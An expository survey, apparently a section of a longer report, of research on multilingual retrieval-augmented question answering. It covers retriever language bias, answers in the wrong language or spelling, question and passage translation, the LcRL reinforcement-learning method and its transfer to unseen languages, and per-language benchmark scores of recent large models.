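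Park and Kim later revised their view. In *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026), they and their colleagues argue that retrievers return so much English mostly because the evidence is in English. They paired each MKQA question with each of 13 query languages, and English Wikipedia held the supporting article for 73% of these pairs. The Japanese edition held it for 1.4% and the Thai edition for 0.5%. The difference is partly due to how they identified supporting articles, because KILT records only English pages and they counted a page in another language only if it was linked to one of those.

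They then fitted a regression that predicts MLRS from the amount of text and evidence in each language, and treated the residual as the retriever's real preference. They conclude that retrievers favour passages in the question's own language. Their averages support this for English, Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese. For French, Italian and Spanish questions, English still scored one to three points higher than the question's language, and for Korean questions, Japanese scored slightly higher than Korean.

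*All Languages Matter* estimates how much this reduces answer accuracy. It found that English and the question's language supplied about 60% of the passages that the BGE reranker chose. The study then sorted the 50 retrieved passages by language, had Llama 3.1 8B answer separately from the best five in each language, and kept the highest-scoring answer. The average score rose from 48.9 to 63.6. Arabic rose from 32.7 to 53.6, Thai from 26.4 to 44.1, and even English gained nine points. This is a generous upper limit, because the model gets several attempts and the correct answer is used to choose among them.

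For a question about who plays the blue lady in *The Fifth Element*, the reranker put five uninformative passages in the question's language first and the useful passage tenth, and the model made up an answer. Retraining the reranker to favour passages that had led to correct answers, whatever their language, raised the average by only one point, so most of the 15-point difference remains.

### Passages in several languages can mislead the model

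Searching many languages puts passages of uneven relevance into one prompt. *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task* describes a Korean question asking who made the song "Barbie Girl". One English passage named the Danish-Norwegian group Aqua, while the Korean passages covered a different "Barbie Girl" video and two animated Barbie films. Llama 3 8B answered that Mozart had made the songs with modern pop producers. GPT-4o answered Aqua from the same passages, and Llama did too when all the passages were in English.

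Shuffling the passages, or putting the English ones first or last, also changed the results, most visibly for Llama. The order made little difference after translation into English. In most of the documented failures, the model follows an irrelevant passage. There is less evidence on passages that directly contradict each other.

Park and Lee tested how passage language affects the generator by translating all the retrieved passages into a single language. With Korean questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.4 when every passage was in Korean, 36.5 when the languages were mixed and 22.9 when every passage was in English. With Chinese questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.5 with Chinese passages, 28.5 with mixed passages and 24.4 with English passages. A Korean passage contains the answer in Korean spelling, which the model can copy, so these results may reflect how easily the model can write the answer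 more than how well it understands English.

One study had models answer the same question in eight languages from the same passages and compared the meanings of the answers. Answers in languages that use the Latin alphabet agreed with each other more. The study calls this a preference for Latin scripts, though the comparison measures how consistent the answers are, not which passages the model relies on.

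### Answers in the wrong language

A chat model that reads English passages tends to answer in English. Chirkova and colleagues gave Command-R a simple instruction in English to answer as briefly as possible. It answered Korean questions in Korean 94% of the time without passages, but only 54% of the time with English passages. The table shows how much the wording of the instruction mattered when the passages were in English. Each cell gives the correct language rate, then character 3-gram recall.

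| Instruction to Command-R | Korean | French | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer briefly (in English) | 54.3 / 23.8 | 47.2 / 59.8 | 41.7 / 32.5 |
| Also: use the language of the question | 67.8 / 24.8 | 64.3 / 60.6 | 53.5 / 35.0 |
| Also: name that language, e.g. "Answer in Russian" | 96.8 / 29.8 | 89.6 / 60.4 | 80.6 / 41.7 |
| The same, with the whole instruction in the user's language | 100 / 33.7 | 98.6 / 62.8 | 96.5 / 53.2 |
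| Also: write names in the user's alphabet | 100 / 33.9 | 99.5 / 66.5 | 97.8 / 54.9 |

Changing only the wording of the instructions raised the Russian score by 22 points. French gained much less, because the French and English answers to a question often contain the same name. Studies that use different instructions can therefore report very different gaps for the same model.

The best wording also depends on the model. SOLAR, a model trained mostly on English, answered in Korean 83% of the time when an English instruction named the language, but only 69% of the time when the instruction was in Korean. For Mixtral, a multilingual model that supports five European languages, adding English passages lowered the Russian score from 41.4 without passages to 32.9, while the share of its answers in Russian fell from 73% to 34%. The passages may well have made its answers more factually accurate,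 but English answers count as wrong.

*Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) used translated versions of existing question sets to vary the language of the question, the instructions and the passages one at a time. In these tests, mixing languages reduced both the accuracy of the answers and the share of answers in the right language.

Small models still often answer in the wrong language. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B on MKQA questions with English evidence, and it answered in the right language for 7% of Norwegian questions and 18% of Khmer questions. The Norwegian figure may be too low because many names are the same in Norwegian and English. The paper trains the model further with reinforcement learning, as Qi and colleagues did with a larger one.

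### Right names in a different spelling

An answer in the right language can still contain a name in the wrong form. Chirkova and colleagues read 50 of Command-R's answers in each of three languages and sorted the problems by cause.

| Problem (cases out of 50) | Russian | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passages didn't contain the answer | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Wrong answer despite a good passage | 4 | 7 | 3 |
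| Right answer with the name in English | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Right answer with a different spelling of the name | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Incomplete or wrong accepted answers | 6 | 15 | 8 |

Search and reading failures together were less common in Russian (8) than in French (11), although Russian scored about 12 points lower. Much of the Russian gap therefore seems to come from how the model writes names, and a Russian reader would often have understood the answer. Chinese had the most search and reading failures (16), so its lower score would have meant worse answers for users. With 50 answers per language, a difference of three or four cases could be due to chance.

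Telling the model to write in the user's script helped a little (last row of the previous table), but many Russian and Chinese answers still contained English names.

### Translating the question

A system can translate the question into English only for the search, or it can also give the English version to the chat model. Chirkova and colleagues translated it only for the search, and accuracy barely changed. Scores stayed at 33.9 in Korean and 66.5 in French, and rose from 54.9 to 55.7 in Russian. BGE-M3 already matches questions to English passages well enough that translating them adds little.

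Translating a question can also make a search fail. One MKQA question in Spanish asks who wrote variations on "Campanita del lugar", the Spanish version of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". The answer is Mozart, but Google Translate turned the question into "Who wrote variations of Tinkerbell of the Place?", and the search returned articles about Peter Pan. In the study that reports this case, GPT-4o averaged 50.2 over 12 languages with translated questions and a search of English Wikipedia, 49.5 with a search of Wikipedia in the question's language, and 55.7 with a search of Wikipedia in every language.

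Park, Kim and colleagues report far larger gains. The table gives their results for Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. The last column shows its scores when it received the question in English.

| Language | Original question and passages | Passages translated into English | Translated passages with quality labels | Question translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 63.8 | 60.2 | 62.8 | 60.7 |
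| Spanish | 63.8 | 61.1 | 63.0 | 61.9 |
| Arabic | 47.8 | 44.0 | 46.4 | 55.1 |
| Japanese | 46.6 | 44.8 | 46.9 | 59.3 |
| Thai | 40.7 | 42.9 | 42.1 | 60.5 |
| Korean | 40.1 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 54.6 |
| Chinese | 37.5 | 37.8 | 37.7 | 59.5 |

Translating the question raised scores by 22 points in Chinese and 20 in Thai, but lowered them by two or three points in Spanish and German. Search improved in every language, so that can't explain why only some scores rose. The final scores are also surprisingly close across languages, with Thai almost level with German. Most likely, the model answered in English and the researchers compared its answers with the accepted English answers. If so, Thai speakers who can read English would benefit, but anyone who can't would still need the answer translated back.

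The researchers' method, DELTA, combines the original question, its English translation and the names of the people or places involved into one long query. It scored between 62.4 and 63.3 in all seven languages, which raises the same doubt. It also lowered the English score from 70.1 to 63.9.

### Translating the passages

The alternative is to translate the retrieved passages instead of the question. *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task* searched Wikipedia in all its languages, translated the passages into English with Google Translate and asked for an answer in the user's language. The table shows the gain on MKQA over leaving the passages untranslated, by group of languages.

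| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.9 | +2.5 |
| Command-R | +3.1 | +5.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | +3.2 | +7.4 |

The smallest model gained the most in low-resource languages, as one would expect if it has the most trouble reading passages in several languages at once. Using GPT-4o as the translator added another 1.3 to 1.6 points on a measure of whether the answer appears in the response.

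These gains don't carry over to every model. When Park, Kim and colleagues repeated the method, it lowered Qwen3-235B's average by 1.7 points and raised that of DeepSeek-V3.1, another large model from China, by 6.2. DeepSeek gained 8.9 points in Thai, 7.2 in German, 5.9 in Chinese and 5.6 in Korean, but also 7.1 in English. Almost all the passages for the English questions were already in English, so something other than translation, such as a difference in the prompts, must account for part of the improvement.

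Translating into the question's language looked even more promising in Park and Lee's experiments. Their full method, DKM-RAG, also has a language model rewrite each translated passage and add information of its own. On Korean questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.0 with DKM-RAG and 37.2 with untranslated passages. But four models of different sizes from different developers all scored between 54.8 and 55.0, which is hard to explain if each one wrote its own answers. In *Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system*, the same method slightly lowered Llama 3.1 8B's Korean score, from 28.5 to 28.3.

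That paper also reports errors introduced by rewriting. Of 1,855 rewritten passages checked for Korean questions from XOR-TyDi QA, 11.5% contained a name, place or date that came from the question and wasn't in the original passage. One question asked when Gwisil Boksin, a Korean general of the seventh century, died. The search returned a passage about the novelist Rumer Godden, who died on 8 November 1998. The rewritten version gave that as the date of the general's death, and the system repeated it. In a Finnish example, rewriting turned *Apocalypse Now* from a war film into a romantic comedy.

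The paper's own method leaves the translations as they are. A language model scores each one from 0 to 5 for meaning, grammar and fluency, and these scores are attached to the passage. The chat model is instructed to trust passages originally in the user's language first, then the best translations. The table averages the results over the six chat models the researchers tested.

| Passages | Korean (MKQA) | Chinese (MKQA) | Finnish (XOR-TyDi QA) |
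|---|---|---|---|
| Untranslated | 31.0 | 25.2 | 55.6 |
| Translated into the question's language | 31.1 | 29.7 | 56.1 |
| Translated and rewritten | 33.1 | 29.0 | 55.6 |
| Translated and labelled by quality | 36.6 | 30.0 | 58.4 |

The labels helped most in Korean, where plain translation had no effect. Park, Kim and colleagues also found their largest gain from labelling in Korean, four points with Qwen3-235B. In the other six languages in their table, labelling changed the score by less than 1.5 points.

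Translation is a less likely explanation for the Chinese gains, because only 5% of the passages for Chinese questions needed translating, compared with 23% for Korean. With five passages per question, at most a quarter of the Chinese questions had a translated passage. The labelled version also had longer instructions, including a firm reminder to answer in the question's language, and the table of prompt wordings above shows how much such a reminder can help.

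Translation therefore seems to help when most of the useful passages are in foreign languages and the chat model handles mixed languages badly. But it adds errors when a name or phrase has an unusual meaning, and rewriting adds more errors.

### Failures of search and failures of reading

Giving the model the right passage is one way to separate the causes. Chirkova and colleagues did this with the English passages that KILT lists for each question.

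| Language | Searches with the right passage in the top five | Score with search | Score with the right passage supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.5% | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| French | 78.4% | 66.5 | 70.4 |
| Russian | 77.1% | 54.9 | 60.5 |
| Korean | 61.5% | 33.9 | 44.1 |

Perfect search would almost close the accuracy gap between French and English. It would cut the gap between Korean and English from 36 points to 27, so about three-quarters of the original gap arises after the search.

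What remains could be a failure to understand the Korean question, to find the answer in the English passage or to write it in Korean. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval*, removed the need to write the answer in a language other than English. They used XQuAD, a set of 1,190 questions with passages that exists in 12 languages, and changed only the language of the question, keeping the passage and the expected answer in English. The table gives F1 scores.

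| Model | English question | Question in another language (average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 83.7 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 76.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 77.9 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 83.3 | 73.1 |

Good chat models scored about five points lower when asked in another language, a much smaller loss than the 27-point drop for Korean in the previous test. The two tests use different questions, models and measures, and Korean may be harder than the average language in XQuAD. Still, the comparison suggests that most of the Korean loss comes from writing the answer, or from scoring that rejects acceptable spellings.

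Instruction tuning made the largest difference. It left Llama 3.1 8B's English score almost unchanged but cut the model's gap from 27 points to 6. The 70B version had a wider gap than the 8B one, and Gao and colleagues suspect that the larger models received too little instruction tuning in languages other than English.

They also estimated which sentence of the English passage most influenced each answer. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, it was the sentence containing the correct answer in 94% of cases when the question was in English and 87% when it was in another language.

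## Reinforcement learning on eight languages, tested on five others

In the systems of the previous section, the chat model has to answer from the results of a single search. Qi and colleagues instead trained the model to judge whether it has found enough information and to search again if it hasn't. They published this method, language-coupled reinforcement learning (LcRL), in January 2026. In their MKQA experiment from the first section, they trained the model on eight languages and tested it on five others, which directly tests whether training in some languages helps users of the rest.

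### How the model searches

The model first writes out its reasoning. If it lacks a fact, it writes a search query, and a program adds the three best passages to the text. The model then reasons again and either answers or sends another query. The first search covers only Wikipedia in the language of the question, the second covers Wikipedia in all the other languages, and any later search covers English.

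The model therefore decides whether to search and what to look for, but the program chooses the language. Qi and colleagues put the user's language first so that passages in other languages, which can conflict with each other, come in only when the model needs them. English is the fallback because its Wikipedia covers the most. Training changes only the chat model, not the ready-made retriever, multilingual E5-base.

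### How the training compares languages

LcRL uses a version of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes the words the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

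Usually every attempt in a group answers the question in the same language, but LcRL's groups have five attempts, one in the question's original language and four in other training languages picked at random. A Chinese attempt might be compared with English and Finnish attempts at the same question. Qi and colleagues expect this to teach the model one good way of searching and reasoning for all languages. As a side effect, a fairly good Chinese attempt may get a negative advantage just because Chinese answers tend to score lower.

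The reward is character 3-gram recall, the measure they also use for testing. They subtract a small penalty from wrong answers that resemble other wrong answers in the group:

penalty = min(1, n / 5) × max(0, m − 0.5)

reward = max(0, recall − 0.02 × penalty)

Here n is the number of wrong answers in the group, and m is the answer's similarity, from 0 to 1, to the closest wrong answer.

Suppose the question asks when Frankie Goes to Hollywood released "The Power of Love". The accepted answer, 1984, contains the sequences 198 and 984. An answer of 1985 or 1983 contains only the first, so its recall is 0.5. The table shows two possible groups, assuming that any answer with a recall below 0.6 counts as wrong.

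| Group | Answer | Recall | Penalty | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five wrong | 1984 (three attempts) | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.82 |
| Two of five wrong | 1985 (two attempts) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.496 | −1.22 |
| All five wrong | 1985 (four attempts) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 | −0.5 |
| All five wrong | 1983 (one attempt) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | +2 |

In the first group, the penalty makes no difference because the advantages would be the same without it. In the second group, all five attempts would have the same reward without the penalty, and the model would learn nothing. The penalty makes training push the model towards 1983, which is just as wrong but makes the shared mistake less common.

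The penalty doesn't affect many shared mistakes, though, because they are completely wrong. Their recall is zero, and the reward can't go below zero. The penalty also compares answers character by character, so it treats the same wrong name in Russian and in French as two unrelated answers.

The penalty is meant to prevent a training failure that *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes. In one of its examples, two attempts made nearly the same plan, sent equivalent queries and got identical passages, but only one ended in the right answer. Each attempt gets a single score, so training on the wrong attempt also discouraged the steps it shared with the right one. Qi and colleagues saw this kind of collapse at around step 160 when they trained a simpler system without LcRL's language-coupled groups and penalty.

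### Results on MKQA

The eight training languages were English, Arabic, Finnish, French, Italian, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. The test added German, Korean, Spanish, Portuguese and Thai. The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores when answering from memory, when answering with a single ordinary search, and after training with LcRL.

| Language | Seen in reinforcement learning | From memory | Single search | LcRL |
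|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | yes | 59.5 | 52.1 | 88.3 |
| Spanish | no | 47.9 | 56.5 | 84.5 |
| German | no | 46.6 | 50.4 | 80.6 |
| Portuguese | no | 44.9 | 30.9 | 80.0 |
| French | yes | 46.5 | 39.9 | 78.9 |
| Italian | yes | 45.4 | 34.1 | 78.2 |
| Finnish | yes | 34.3 | 43.8 | 75.0 |
| Russian | yes | 29.0 | 34.7 | 63.5 |
| Thai | no | 22.3 | 19.8 | 48.6 |
| Arabic | yes | 19.4 | 25.4 | 46.9 |
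| Japanese | yes | 18.7 | 27.0 | 39.3 |
| Chinese | yes | 21.6 | 21.3 | 35.4 |
| Korean | no | 12.5 | 17.1 | 33.8 |
| Average, seen | | 34.3 | 34.8 | 63.2 |
| Average, unseen | | 34.8 | 34.9 | 65.5 |

The per-language scores are almost certainly character 3-gram recall. The paper's captions don't name the measure, but the averages over the seen languages match that column of the main results. The match also means the headline score of 63.2 leaves out the five unseen languages.

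The seen and unseen languages started level, and the unseen ones finished slightly ahead. The unseen group has more languages in the Latin alphabet, but that doesn't explain the result. Among Latin-alphabet languages, the seen ones gained 33.7 points over answering from memory and the unseen ones 35.2. Among the others, the seen ones gained 24.1 points and the unseen ones 23.8.

Script made a much larger difference. After training, the seven languages written in the Latin alphabet averaged 80.8 and the other six 44.6. The gap between the two groups grew from 26 points to 36, although the average for the other six more than doubled.

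Qi and colleagues ran the same experiment on two smaller models, and one of them gave a different result.

| Model | Seen languages, from memory | Seen, LcRL | Unseen languages, from memory | Unseen, LcRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.4 | 57.0 | 28.7 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.3 | 54.9 | 29.4 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.3 | 63.2 | 34.8 | 65.5 |

Qwen3-4B gained 26 points in the seen languages but only 17 in the unseen ones. This difference is about ten points among both the Latin-alphabet languages and the others. So the claim that it doesn't matter whether a language is included in training holds for two of the three models. Qi and colleagues averaged each score over three rounds of answering, but they don't report repeating the training itself, whose results can vary from run to run. The difference for Qwen3-4B could therefore be partly due to chance, as could the lack of one for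 the other two models.

### Supervised fine-tuning and Search-R1

The researchers compared LcRL with several other ways of training the same model. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on questions with retrieved passages and correct answers. D-RAG also trains it to compare conflicting passages before answering. Search-R1, from 2025, uses reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward to teach a model to search. The researchers made mSearch-R1 by adding LcRL's order of searches to Search-R1, without the language-coupled groups or the penalty. The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B on both question sets.

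| Method | MKQA, 8 seen languages | MKQA, 5 unseen | XOR-TyDi QA, 5 seen | XOR-TyDi QA, 2 unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 34.3 | 34.8 | 22.7 | 17.3 |
| Single search | 34.8 | 34.9 | 31.8 | 12.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.3 | 38.6 | 38.9 | 12.1 |
| D-RAG | 46.7 | 40.2 | 42.3 | 13.0 |
| Search-R1 | 37.4 | 34.9 | 28.1 | 7.3 |
| mSearch-R1 | 50.8 | 54.8 | 38.7 | 10.5 |
| LcRL | 63.2 | 65.5 | 48.9 | 13.4 |

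On MKQA, supervised fine-tuning helped seen and unseen languages equally, but by less than four points. Only D-RAG clearly gained more in the languages it was trained on, improving on a single search by 12 points in those and five in the others. mSearch-R1 and LcRL gained the most, and their full gains carried over to the unseen languages.

LcRL has an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on the same measure that the table reports. On a stricter measure, which requires the response to contain the accepted answer in full, its lead over mSearch-R1 on MKQA falls from 12.4 points to 7.0 (47.6 against 40.6).

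The single-search baseline is also unusually weak. Searching once lowered the score in English, French, Italian and Portuguese, while Chirkova and colleagues found that searching all 13 Wikipedias helped Command-R in every language. Their system had a stronger retriever, a reranker and five passages instead of three. Some of LcRL's gain may therefore reflect the weakness of the baseline.

Another part probably comes from learning to write answers in the expected form. Qwen3-8B wrote 74% of its MKQA answers in the user's language with a single search and 99% after LcRL's training. The instructions name the language to use, and a model that learns to follow them in Italian could easily do the same in Portuguese.

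### Why Bengali and Telugu didn't improve

On XOR-TyDi QA, the researchers trained on English, Arabic, Finnish, Japanese, Korean and Russian and left out Bengali and Telugu. The score for the five seen languages in the test rose from 22.7 to 48.9. The score fell from 17.8 to 15.8 for Bengali and from 16.7 to 11.0 for Telugu, both lower than when the model answered from memory.

The fall in Bengali and Telugu seems to come from search rather than from the reinforcement learning. Every method that searched scored lower in both languages than the model did from memory, including a single search with no training (13.9 and 11.3). LcRL had the best Bengali score of the methods that searched. With 427 Bengali and 351 Telugu test questions, the two-point fall in Bengali could also be chance, but the Telugu fall is less likely to be. The smaller models did no better from memory than with LcRL, and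 all their scores in the two languages lay between 7 and 13.

Still, the training did not repair the damage in Bengali and Telugu as it did in Korean, where a single search lowered the score from 21.3 to 13.2 and LcRL raised it to 35.0. This suggests that Bengali and Telugu did not recover because they were absent from the training.

Korean weakens that argument, though, because it was unseen on MKQA and its score still rose from 17.1 with a single search to 33.8 with LcRL. Bengali and Telugu probably had a second problem, either in the retriever or in how well the model handles the languages. The test questions have answers in the Wikipedia of the question's language, so the first search should have been able to find them. Qi and colleagues can't tell whether it did, because neither question set marks which passages in their collection are relevant.

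### Which parts of LcRL matter

The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, using Qwen2.5-3B and the seen languages of MKQA. Without any training or search, that model scores 27.4.

| Version | Character 3-gram recall | Contains the full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full LcRL | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| No penalty for similar wrong answers | 42.2 | 30.8 |
| Exact-match reward | 20.2 | 18.0 |
| Ordinary groups instead of language-coupled ones | 45.7 | 30.4 |
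| No multilingual search | 38.5 | 27.9 |
| PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm | 21.7 | 15.5 |

The choice of reward matters most. With exact match as the reward, the trained model did worse than the untrained model answering from memory. A small model seldom writes an answer that matches exactly, so nearly all its attempts score zero and it has little to learn from. *CroSearch-R1* (Qi, Mo and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author, reports a similar effect with a related method. Its model was trained on English, French, Thai and Arabic, with no languages held out, and the score fell from 61.4 to 33.5 without the 3-gram reward.

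Surprisingly, the run with the penalty scores 15 points higher in the table, although the penalty can never take more than 0.01 off a reward. The worked example above shows one way so small a penalty could matter, which is by breaking ties. But it applies only to partly right answers, and if training sometimes collapses by chance, one run with the penalty and one without can't show that the penalty prevented the collapse.

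Qi and colleagues also varied the training data. LcRL trained on a quarter of the questions beat every other method trained on all of them. It got worse as they cut the number of training languages, and with only one language it did no better than the other methods, which makes sense because there were no other languages to couple it with.

### A retest with a newer agent

*MARS* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, November 2026) compared LcRL with a new system on the same split of MKQA languages, using newer Qwen3.5 models. With the 9-billion-weight model, LcRL's exact-match score was 27.2 in the seen languages and 25.6 in the unseen ones. A single ordinary search scored 25.4 and 23.9, so LcRL had lost nearly all of its earlier lead.

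The researchers suggest that LcRL struggled because exact-match rewards are too sparse, which implies that they retrained it with such a reward instead of its own. The earlier experiments had already shown that LcRL does badly under those conditions, so its poor result here isn't quite a failed replication. It does mean that the method depends heavily on its reward, and that good scores on character overlap don't guarantee many exact answers.

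In MARS, the model searches Wikipedia for exact strings using text-search commands instead of a retriever, and it chooses the language of each search. A search finds a name only if the spelling matches the text, so MARS extracts titles and alternative names from the results and shows them to the model. For a Chinese question about who voiced Belle in *Beauty and the Beast*, the model searched Chinese Wikipedia and didn't find the answer, but a passage gave the film's English title. It then searched for that title in English and found the answer, Paige O'Hara.

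The paper also reports how well the same model used these commands before any training. Comparing the trained model with this baseline isolates the effect of training better than comparing it with answering from memory. The table gives exact-match scores for the 9-billion-weight model.

| Languages | In MARS's training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, French, Italian, Finnish | yes | 44.9 | 48.1 |
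| Spanish, Portuguese, German | no | 41.8 | 46.5 |
| Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic | yes | 8.7 | 33.2 |
| Korean | no | 3.4 | 29.1 |
| Thai | no | 15.9 | 19.3 |

Training helped most in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, and Korean gained as much as the training languages. Only Thai gained much less. Overall, MARS scored 40.6 in the seen languages and 37.6 in the unseen ones. Thai accounts for most of that gap, so the average is a poor guide to results in a typical unseen language.

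### Other studies that held languages out

LcRL combines searching and answering. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) tested answering alone, with models that answer from memory. They trained on multiple-choice questions about 56,324 facts, each in 12 languages. The model answers a question in all 12 languages at once and earns a point for each right answer. It loses half a point for an answer that isn't among the options and gets a bonus point if all 12 are right. Training compares eight such sets of answers, so languages don't compete with each other as they do in LcRL.

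They then tested free-form answers to different questions, in seven of the training languages and ten languages not used in training. The table shows the scores before training and the change under each method. OLMo-2 was pretrained mainly on English, while Qwen2.5 is multilingual.

| Method | OLMo-2 7B, seen | OLMo-2 7B, unseen | Qwen2.5 7B, seen | Qwen2.5 7B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6 | 13.3 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
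| Supervised fine-tuning | +1.3 | −0.3 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | +8.4 | +5.9 | +9.4 | +8.2 |
| Imitating the model's own English answers | +11.8 | +8.9 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
| More pretraining on translated talks | −7.5 | −5.0 | −8.8 | −12.0 |

Most of the gain from reinforcement learning carried over to the unseen languages, though not to every one. In OLMo-2, accuracy rose by 12.6 points in Catalan, 11.5 in Dutch and 10.7 in Vietnamese, but fell by 2.1 in Greek and 0.4 in Hebrew.

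Von Rad and colleagues explain the gains by what happens inside the model. For a Spanish question whose answer is London, the untrained OLMo-2 ranked the English "London" high in its later layers but not the Spanish "Londres". After training, "Londres" ranked above "London". If this is typical, the model often knows the fact and has to learn to express it in the user's language. That would fit the finding in the previous section that most of the Korean loss arose after the search. Simply adding more text did not help. As the last row of the table shows, further pretraining on 235.5 million tokens, mostly translated TED talks, left both models worse at answering freely, even in the languages it covered.

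Several studies have tried the same thing with mathematics and logic puzzles, which test reasoning more than knowledge. In the largest, *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models in each of 11 languages separately and in all 11 together, and kept Italian, Korean and Portuguese out of every run. After training in all 11, accuracy on the kinds of puzzle used in training rose by 24.2 points in Italian and 26.6 in Korean, compared with an average of 23.5 in the training languages.

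With training in one language at a time, French gained 25.6 points from French data and only one point less from Spanish data. Swahili gained 32.2 points from its own data but only 20.5 from the next best language, Telugu. So a language left out of training loses little if it has well-covered relatives, and much more if it doesn't.

*Think Natively* (2025) found a similar pattern with fewer languages. Training on French alone helped Portuguese, Spanish and English more than training on Japanese alone did, while training on Japanese helped Chinese and Vietnamese more. Korean benefited least. But in MARS and *GRPO Beyond English*, Korean gained about as much as any language, possibly because those systems were trained on many languages at once.

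Like *PolyFact*, *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) found that reinforcement learning carries over to other languages better than supervised fine-tuning does. With Chinese training data, reinforcement learning scored 17.6 points higher in Chinese and about 25 points higher in German and Spanish.

Dobler and colleagues also found losses that don't show in average scores. On hard mathematics problems, which weren't in the training, Qwen3-8B lost 14.1 points in the language it had trained on and 18.1 in the others. Training on English prompts mostly prevented this. Qwen3 models trained only on Swahili or Telugu got much worse at puzzles with English text, although they maintained their performance in the training language. Nobody has run this kind of check on LcRL, which Qi and colleagues tested only on question answering.

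### How far the results reach

The models in these experiments have between one and nine billion weights, far fewer than the systems that most people use. Qi and colleagues tested LcRL with only one retriever. A better retriever might have improved accuracy in Bengali and Telugu, or its failure to do so might have shown that the model couldn't read the passages. No one has yet published a comparison of LcRL trained with and without a given language.

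None of the unseen languages was new to the models. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B could already answer some questions in every language tested. The training improved its use of languages it could already process.

The evidence points the other way for languages that were rare in a model's training data. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) continued the pretraining of Qwen3.5 4B, which has broad language coverage, on text in 20 African languages. Performance barely improved in five languages left out of this training (Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof). When the researchers extended the training to 50 languages, with a modest amount of text in each new one, performance improved substantially in those five and did not fall in the original 20.

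## Recent large models answering from memory

The models in the last section had at most nine billion parameters, and most of them could search. People also ask much larger models factual questions, and these models often answer from memory in dozens of languages. Developers seldom disclose how much of each language, if any, a model saw in pretraining. For example, *Behold Mythos!*, an overview from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as undisclosed. Researchers can measure how well these models do in each language but have to infer what caused a low score.

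### Scores that developers publish

*Multilingual support*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, gives results by language on Global-MMLU, a translated version of a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Each figure is a percentage of the same model's English score. The table shows six of the 14 languages other than English, with the strongest model at the top and the smallest at the bottom.

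| Model | Spanish | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 97.0 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

By this measure the gap has almost closed in the strongest model, and in the smaller ones only Yoruba is more than a few points behind English. In an October 2025 edition of the page, Anthropic reported Yoruba scores at 46.1% to 78.9% of the English score for the five models then listed, and Swahili scores at 64.7% to 89.5%. That edition used a different translation of the questions, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the rise is probably real.

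These scores overstate the models' ability. The questions come from English-language exams, so they mostly test facts that English text covers well. The model also picks from four options, so it never has to write a foreign name in Korean or Arabic, which is where much of the loss arose in the experiments with retrieved documents. Anthropic ran the models at their highest effort setting and left out questions that the models didn't answer or that safety filters blocked. The omitted questions made up at most 1.7% of the questions for any score, but that is more than any of the gaps in the Claude Fable 5.2 row.

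### Questions written separately for each language

The gap looks much wider when the questions are about local matters and the model has to write the answer. *MultiLoKo*, built by two researchers at Meta, tests this in 31 languages. The researchers took paragraphs from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each language. Annotators rated each topic from 1 (local, such as a Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden) to 5 (global, such as YouTube), and the researchers dropped everything rated above 3. Native speakers then wrote 500 questions per language, each with one short answer. Two other people answered every question, and the researchers discarded any question where either of them disagreed with the original answer.

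An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one. Of the 11 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with an average of 34.4 and a gap of 34.8 points between its best and worst languages. Llama 3.1 405B had almost the same average (34.3) with a gap of 39.2, and GPT-4o averaged 34.0 with a gap of 48.8. A model can also have a small gap because it scores low in every language. One version of Qwen2.5 72B had a gap of only 8 points, but its average was 2.5.

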